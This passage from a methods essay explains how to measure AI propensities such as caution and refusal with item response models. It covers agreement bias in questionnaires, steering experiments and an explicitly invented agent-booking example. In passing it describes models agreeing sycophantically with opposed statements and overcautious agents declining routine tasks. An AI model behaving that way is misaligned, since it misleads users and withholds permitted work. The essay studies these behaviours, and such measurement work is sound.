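A more basic requirement is that a model shouldn't accept a strong statement and its opposite. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, examined this in 56 language models, 46 of them open. They used the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item inventory of five broad personality traits, and 24 scales and tasks that measure attitudes to risk. About half of the personality items are reversed, so that "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism and "I keep my cool" counts against it. Their formula for a response is

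x = m + k(theta − m) + b + noise,

where m is the middle of the rating scale, k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one, and b is a bias towards one end of the scale whatever the item says.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones. A respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. Forward items alone could not distinguish the two. Across many respondents, differences in the trait move the forward and reversed averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If rho is the correlation between the two averages, bias accounts for (1 + rho)/2 of the variation between respondents.

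| | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reversed averages, five traits | −0.82 to −0.69 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
| Share of variation due to bias, five traits | 9–16% | 81–90% |
| Correlation between the share of reversed items and internal consistency, 29 instruments | −0.41 | −0.95 |

The human figures for personality come from 20,993 people. Five language models gave the same number to every personality item, but excluding them only lowered the positive correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74. The last row of the table gives the reliability of the language models' answers, measured by Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of internal consistency. Alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, which most psychologists would call good or excellent, but around zero on balanced instruments. The high values therefore mostly reflected the models'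 consistent tendency to agree or disagree with items.

These shares don't show how large the bias is in any one model. If developers train their systems towards similar personalities, the trait will vary little between models, and even a moderate bias will account for most of the differences in their scores. The ten proprietary models averaged a bias of 0.23 across the instruments with both kinds of item, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average human. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's. Bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality instruments, which makes caution harder to measure.

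Choice tasks were also affected, because some models favoured an option for its label or position rather than its risk. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy is the cause, because some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Sycophancy probably was the cause in Buchan's experiment, where agreement with both sides fell from 93 to 5 per cent when the prompt no longer described a casual chat between friends.

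### Agreement bias and folding

Agreement bias prevents both kinds of response model from measuring the intended trait, even if one of them fits the answers. Fitting a dominance model to the raw ratings can yield a single, well-measured trait, but that trait will be readiness to agree. If the evaluator first reverse-scores the items worded in the opposite direction, those items will correlate negatively with the others and look like bad items. An ideal-point model may place "I refuse whenever a request could conceivably be misused" and "I never refuse anything" close together on the scale, because the same systems agree with both.

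True folding can also make someone accept two opposed statements, but only mild ones. If two GGUM statements with a discrimination of 1 and a threshold of −1 are located at −0.5 and +0.5, a respondent at 0 accepts both with a probability of 0.47. If they are at −3 and +3, the probability of accepting both is at most 0.02 for any respondent. A respondent at +4 may reject both mild statements but will accept a statement at +4, whereas a system biased towards disagreement will reject that one too.

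Meyer and colleagues' formula can't make this distinction, because it treats ratings as a straight-line function of the trait. If an extreme respondent disagreed with two opposed statements because both were too mild, the formula would score that respondent as average on the trait and biased towards disagreement. I don't think this explains their results, since people who rated the same personality statements showed the usual negative correlation. It could matter for a questionnaire with many intermediate items, like those psychologists have written for people.

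Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found that the content of a statement matters. They gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires, one item at a time, and reduced each questionnaire to a single score. The first principal component explained 47.1 per cent of the variation in these scores, and the second 12.0 per cent. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value, although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, thinking style and values.

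If the component were pure agreement bias, a statement's content should not affect how strongly it correlates with the component. Three raters who didn't know the hypothesis judged the statements on six properties. Statements that attribute an inner life to the respondent correlated more positively with the component, and socially desirable statements more negatively. Telling systems to answer as a typical human also reduced their disagreement with one another about some statements, and a score that gave those statements the most weight correlated with the component at 0.86. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the component partly reflects how willing a system is to claim experiences for itself.

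The six ratings together explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between statements, so agreement bias could still account for much of the component. The two studies tested different models, so their results may also differ for that reason. Meyer and colleagues mostly tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, while the other sample included systems such as GPT-5.4-Pro, which had the lowest score on the component. Whatever the reason, two systems can get different scores for empathy or emotional control without differing in those traits. Statements about refusing requests don't require a system to claim feelings, so this problem should affect them less, but they would still need reversed counterparts.

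### When self-description matches behaviour

Meyer and colleagues cite research supporting questionnaires, in which personality inventories gave reliable and valid measurements of language models and the measured personality carried over into the text the models wrote. But they also cite a study in which self-reported traits correlated only weakly with behaviour.

These findings need not conflict. Researchers can prompt a single model to adopt very different personalities, and a model told to be timid may describe itself as timid and write timidly. The questionnaire then predicts behaviour because the self-description and the writing both follow the prompt. Default systems differ less in personality, and bias makes up more of the difference between their scores. A questionnaire could therefore be good for checking whether a persona prompt has worked but poor for ranking several developers'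 default systems by caution.

A repeatable score can still reflect bias, because Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was stable across similar questionnaires. More specific self-reports are easier to check. An evaluator can ask whether a system would refuse a particular request and then send the request, as in the study of predicted refusals described earlier. If half the questions ask "Would you refuse this?" and half ask "Would you answer this?", a system that says yes to everything will do no better than chance.

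## How to test which structure fits a given propensity

The studies of refusal, deference and caution had almost no chance of finding a single-peaked item. To find out which structure fits a propensity, an evaluator needs data in which a peak could appear. If one does appear, she should look for other explanations before accepting it.

### Writing and recording the items

The evaluator chooses one kind of response, such as what an agent does when a user gives it a task, and then writes items that cover the whole scale. To measure caution, she can vary the stakes. Almost any agent should hesitate to wipe a company's only backup, but only an extremely cautious one would hesitate to rename a file. She also needs some items where the scored response lies between two others, such as asking a question before acting.

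*Microstate Response Model* offers a quick check on these intermediate items. It treats each recorded response as a collection of hidden reasons and proves that, under its assumptions, a curve can peak only if there are at least two reasons for scoring 0, though two reasons do not guarantee a peak. For example, an agent that doesn't ask which date a traveller meant may have guessed, as a reckless agent would, or refused to book anything, as an overcautious one would. If the evaluator can think of only one reason for a 0, the item is probably one-sided.

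Lei and Rodriguez warn against a test made up mostly of intermediate items. Four or five items with clearly rising curves, at different locations, would give the scale a direction. A pilot run then shows whether responses vary enough. The evaluator should replace any items that nearly every system passes, like those in the three datasets that Stewart and colleagues could not use.

She should also record what each system did before deciding whether it was right. For the travel item, the entries could be "booked at once", "asked" and "declined". Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote multiple-choice items that make this easy. Two of the three options are the natural choices of systems biased towards opposite ends of the scale, and a strongly biased system should never pick the third. When the third option is correct, a wrong answer shows the direction of the error. Their analysis discards this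 information by reducing every answer to right or wrong. If she keeps it, she can switch between behaviour scoring and correctness scoring later. If two raters often disagree about the direction of an error, she has to rewrite the categories, since no response model can repair them.

### Plotting response rates without a model

Next, the evaluator plots each item's response rate against an estimate of the trait, without assuming a shape for the curve. The estimate is the sum of the other items, which psychometricians call the rest score. Before adding them up, the evaluator reverses any item on which more caution leads to a 0. The sum must exclude the plotted item because a score of 1 on it would raise the total, so even random responses would seem to rise with the trait.

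With hundreds of respondents, the evaluator can group them by rest score and plot the rate in each group. Kernel smoothing avoids sharp boundaries between groups. It estimates the curve at a given level by averaging all the responses, with the most weight on respondents near that level. *KernSmoothIRT* (2012), which presents a software package for the method, recommends it for exploring data, including checking whether curves really rise. According to *A novel nonparametric framework for DIF detection using kernel-smoothed item response curves* (2025), the exact weighting function usually makes little difference, but too wide a neighbourhood can hide important features of the data. A peak is one such feature, so she should try several widths.

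Few AI studies have enough respondents for this. *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory* (2017) warns that flexible curves are often unstable with few responses. Suppose an evaluator divides 40 language models into five groups of eight, and the response rate falls from 74 per cent in one group to 30 per cent in the next. That drop is only about two standard errors, compared with about seven if each group had 100 independent members. With 40 language models, an apparent peak justifies collecting more data but not yet adopting an ideal-point model.

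### Moving one system along the scale

An evaluator can vary how cautious a single AI system is, which psychologists can't easily do with a person. The methods include graded prompts, further training, and steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity. The evaluator runs every item many times at each setting. If the settings change only the system's caution, the response rates trace each item's curve directly, without the false peaks that differences in ability or developer can create in comparisons between systems.

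The settings are not trait levels. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), stronger steering moved a model's choices steadily from introverted to extraverted statements, but the choices changed at unevenly spaced points. Uneven spacing can only stretch or squeeze a curve, whereas putting the settings in the wrong order can turn a rise into a peak. For example, when Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed one Qwen model to prefer risk strongly, its choices were extremely risk-averse. The evaluator should therefore order the settings by rest score rather than by the prompts' instructions.

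She also has to check that steering affects the responses she wants to study. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering significantly changed models' numerical self-ratings in the expected direction for 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. In the other seven, a flat curve might only mean that the steering had failed.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a steering vector can change a model's questionnaire answers about risk-taking with no clear effect on its behaviour. They compared nine ways of building such vectors in four open models, using two questionnaires and two games in which players can keep going for a larger reward but risk a loss. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors. Vectors built from personality descriptions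 met this standard in 31 of 40 questionnaire comparisons and in none of the 40 behavioural ones. Increasing the steering strength did not make these vectors change behaviour. Vectors built from a model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons but had only weak effects on the questionnaires.

An evaluator who steered a model with personality descriptions and plotted its behaviour would probably find every curve flat, and might wrongly blame the items. The vectors that did change behaviour may not have changed a general appetite for risk, since they kept only 7 per cent of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues tried them on the other game. Vectors built from task instructions changed both questionnaire answers and behaviour, but kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities.

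A rest score is meaningful only if one change moves all the items. The evaluator should therefore check that steering raises every item she expects it to raise, and compare its effects with those of random vectors of the same strength. If steering raises only the items that resemble the steering material, she is probably measuring a narrow habit.

Prompts are easier to use, but they may push a system to an extreme. In a small experiment with five trials per condition, *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) found that prompting raised both self-report and behavioural scores to their ceilings, with almost no variation. If no setting produces moderate behaviour, the test cannot detect a peak in the middle.

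A prompt can also determine the result. To induce strong risk aversion, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than double the expected value. The resulting curve partly measures how well the model applies that rule. A general description of the disposition would let the system set its own threshold. Several wordings would also help, as in *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which created personas with three prompting strategies. Combining prompts with internal steering is risky, because in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* a character description in the prompt cancelled the steering completely.

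The test's main weakness is that an instructed disposition may differ from a default one. A model told to be cautious may imitate a cautious assistant from its training data and show habits that systems cautious by default lack. Even asking for neutrality can change a system's disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated the risk aversion of Llama 3.2 at −2.79 without a prompt and +1.33 when the prompt asked for no systematic preference.

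The evaluator can check for this problem by giving the same items to a varied set of unprompted systems. If their response rates are close to the steered curve at the same rest scores, the curve probably applies to default behaviour too. If not, she should not use it to compare unprompted systems. Training avoids the artificiality of an instruction, but it may also change a system's skill, as it may have done with the Minesweeper agents.

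### Comparing fitted models

If the plots suggest a peak, the evaluator fits a dominance model, an ideal-point model and a multidimensional dominance model to the same responses, then compares how well they predict responses left out of the fitting.

Stewart and colleagues' procedure is a good template, although they compared only dominance models. For each of their five splits of the data, they fitted every model from 20 random starting points and kept the fit that best explained the training responses, without using the held-out responses to choose. The odd result for the one-dimensional 2PL occurred despite the multiple starting points. An evaluator who sees a result like that should suspect the fitting program before rejecting the model.

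An evaluator should also count parameters. With 81 language models and 398 items, the 2PL has 877 parameters, one for each language model and two for each item. The GGUM for yes-or-no responses would have 1,275, as many as the three-parameter dominance model that Stewart and colleagues fitted, so she could compare those two without giving either the advantage of extra parameters.

Adding unnamed dimensions takes many more parameters. When Stewart and colleagues went from two dimensions to ten, the number of parameters rose from 1,754 to 8,770, while the log-loss stayed between 0.282 and 0.287. Their model with three named dimensions had only 1,039 parameters and a better log-loss of 0.258, because each item depended on just one dimension, which they had chosen in advance. An evaluator who suspects a second trait should decide beforehand which items measure it.

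Overall fit can't settle the choice between dominance and ideal-point models because, as *Item Responding in Personality Assessment* pointed out, an ideal-point model can also fit items whose response curves only rise. Overall fit is also an average, so if only one item in sixty has a curve with a peak, even a large error on that item will hardly affect the average.

A model with the wrong structure can still do well on some measures of fit. In the immigration survey that Lei and Rodriguez analysed, all three models reproduced the overall distribution of answers to each question reasonably well, even though the dominance model was far worse on the measure that penalises complexity. Its ranking of respondents also seemed unrelated to their political party, whereas both unfolding models tended to separate Democrats from Republicans. None of the models had used party membership, so this was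 an independent check. For AI systems, behaviour on a different kind of task could provide such a check.

The evaluator therefore has to examine the errors for each item at each level. A rising curve fitted to an item with a central peak will usually be too high at both ends and too low in the middle. A good ideal-point model should remove this pattern, and most of its advantage should come from the items she expected to peak. She should also check for a second trait, as with warmth and the café statement.

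Small samples of related systems can mislead a researcher at every stage. Suppose she tests ten families of six language models, and responses within a family correlate at 0.6 even when the models' trait levels are equal. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the equivalent number of independent respondents as n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the number of systems, m is the family size and r is the correlation. Her 60 models are therefore equivalent to only 15 independent respondents.

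A single model family can create a misleading peak. If a developer trains all its models to ask before booking a trip, and those models are moderately cautious, the rate of asking will peak at moderate caution in the sample even if caution doesn't affect asking. Randomly holding out individual responses won't reveal this, because the remaining data still contain responses from the same family. The evaluator should instead hold out whole families and check whether the peak remains. Steering experiments should also be repeated across families, since hundreds of runs of one system provide evidence about only that system.

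### An invented test of one agent

All the data in this example are invented. An evaluator gives an agent seven prompts, from very reckless (−3) to very cautious (+3), and runs each of six tasks 100 times under each prompt. On five tasks, she records a 1 if the agent holds back. On the sixth, a booking task, she records a 1 if the agent asks which of two dates the traveller meant.

| Response rate at each setting | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
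|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back from wiping a backup | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Holds back from paying a new supplier | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Holds back from overwriting a report | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Holds back from sending a routine email | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Holds back from renaming a file | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
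| Rest score for booking (sum of the five rates above) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 3.44 | 4.26 | 4.76 |
| Booking: asks which date | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Booking: books at once | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Booking: declines to book | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The rest score rises at every step, so the prompts worked in the intended order. The agent asks about the date most often at +1 and less often after that, even though it holds back more and more on the other tasks. The zeros at the two ends have different causes, since the agent nearly always books at once at −3 and usually declines at +3.

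Too much smoothing would hide the peak. An evaluator might weight a setting at distance d by 1 − (d/h)², or by zero if d is greater than h. With h = 1.5, the smoothed rates for asking at 0, +1, +2 and +3 are 0.58, 0.67, 0.55 and 0.40. With h = 4, they are 0.44, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.53, so the rates no longer fall.

The booking item can also make an item with no real peak look peaked. When the rest score for the file-renaming item includes the booking item, that score drops from 4.34 at +2 to 4.24 at +3, which puts the two most cautious settings in the wrong order. Holding back from renaming then appears to fall from 0.82 to 0.50 at the top of the scale. Without the booking item, the rest scores are 3.76 and 3.94, and the renaming curve rises throughout. Removing the renaming item leaves the booking item's peak in place, so the booking item is the source of the problem. An evaluator who finds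 several peaked items should remove each one in turn and recalculate the rest scores.

The five rising items follow 2PL curves with a discrimination of 1.5 when the settings are at −3 to +3 on the caution scale. The evaluator keeps those positions and fits a 2PL curve to the booking item, getting a discrimination of 0.34 and a location of 1.46. The last column of the next table shows a GGUM item with a discrimination of 1, a location of 1 and a threshold of −1.

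| Caution | Observed rate of asking | 2PL prediction | Observed minus 2PL | GGUM prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.34 | 0.30 | +0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | +0.24 | 0.57 |
| +1 | 0.74 | 0.46 | +0.28 | 0.73 |
| +2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | +0.03 | 0.57 |
| +3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | −0.33 | 0.29 |

The 2PL's predictions are too high at both ends and too low around the peak. But their average equals the observed average of 0.39, so a check of each item's pass rate, like the one Spagliardi and colleagues made, would not detect the misfit. The log-loss on this item is 0.62 for the 2PL and 0.53 for the GGUM. Averaged over all six items, with the other five curves unchanged, the difference shrinks to 0.015.

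The difference is clearer when the models predict results for a setting left out of the fitting. If the evaluator fits both models without the results at +3, the 2PL predicts that the agent will ask 87 per cent of the time there, while the GGUM predicts about 30 per cent, which matches the observed rate.

Asking could still be a separate habit that the +1 prompt happens to encourage. To find out, the evaluator can add booking tasks with higher and lower stakes. If asking is a halfway point between acting and declining, it should peak at a lower caution setting when the stakes are high and at a higher one when they are low. If it is a separate habit, it should peak at roughly the same setting whatever the stakes.

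Suppose the peak moves with the stakes and also appears in two unrelated agents. A 2PL then suits the five rising items, but the item on asking about the date needs an unfolding curve. Since the evaluator recorded all three outcomes for that item, she can instead score them in order as 0, 1 and 2, like the answers about household chemicals, and fit a graded response model. The item's mean score rises at every setting, from 0.04 to 1.68.

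### Choosing how to score the propensity

When the evaluator needs a peaked curve, the choice of model depends mainly on the scoring. The GGUM suits agreement with statements. The band model, which multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one, suits tasks where a range of propensity levels leads to the right answer. If she can work out the limits of that range from the task itself, she only has to estimate one number for each system, which helps a lot when the sample is small. She should then use steering to check that success drops near those limits.

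| Evidence | Decision | Reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Every curve rises, including those of intermediate items | Use one dominance scale | No systems or settings lie near one end of the scale |
| Some curves rise and others only fall, and one kind of error increases as the other decreases | Reverse-score the falling items and use one dominance scale | A falling item also rises over part of the range |
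| The total correctness score peaks, but no single item does | Reverse-score as above, and report the two error rates separately | Both error rates can fall together |
| Opposite errors can fall together, or steering moves only one group of items | Use two scales | The second dimension forms an arch when plotted against the first |
| An item peaks, and the evaluator recorded the responses on both sides | Score the responses in order and fit a graded response model | The middle response turns out to be a separate habit |
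| A correctness item peaks in steered and unprompted systems, and a second trait does not explain it | Fit the band model | Success does not drop near the limits |
| An agreement item peaks under the same conditions | Fit an unfolding model such as the GGUM | There are too few rising items to tell the two sides apart |
| There are too few independent systems, steering fails, or the peak depends on one family | Report rates only, separately for each kind of item | New systems or better items make the curves stable |
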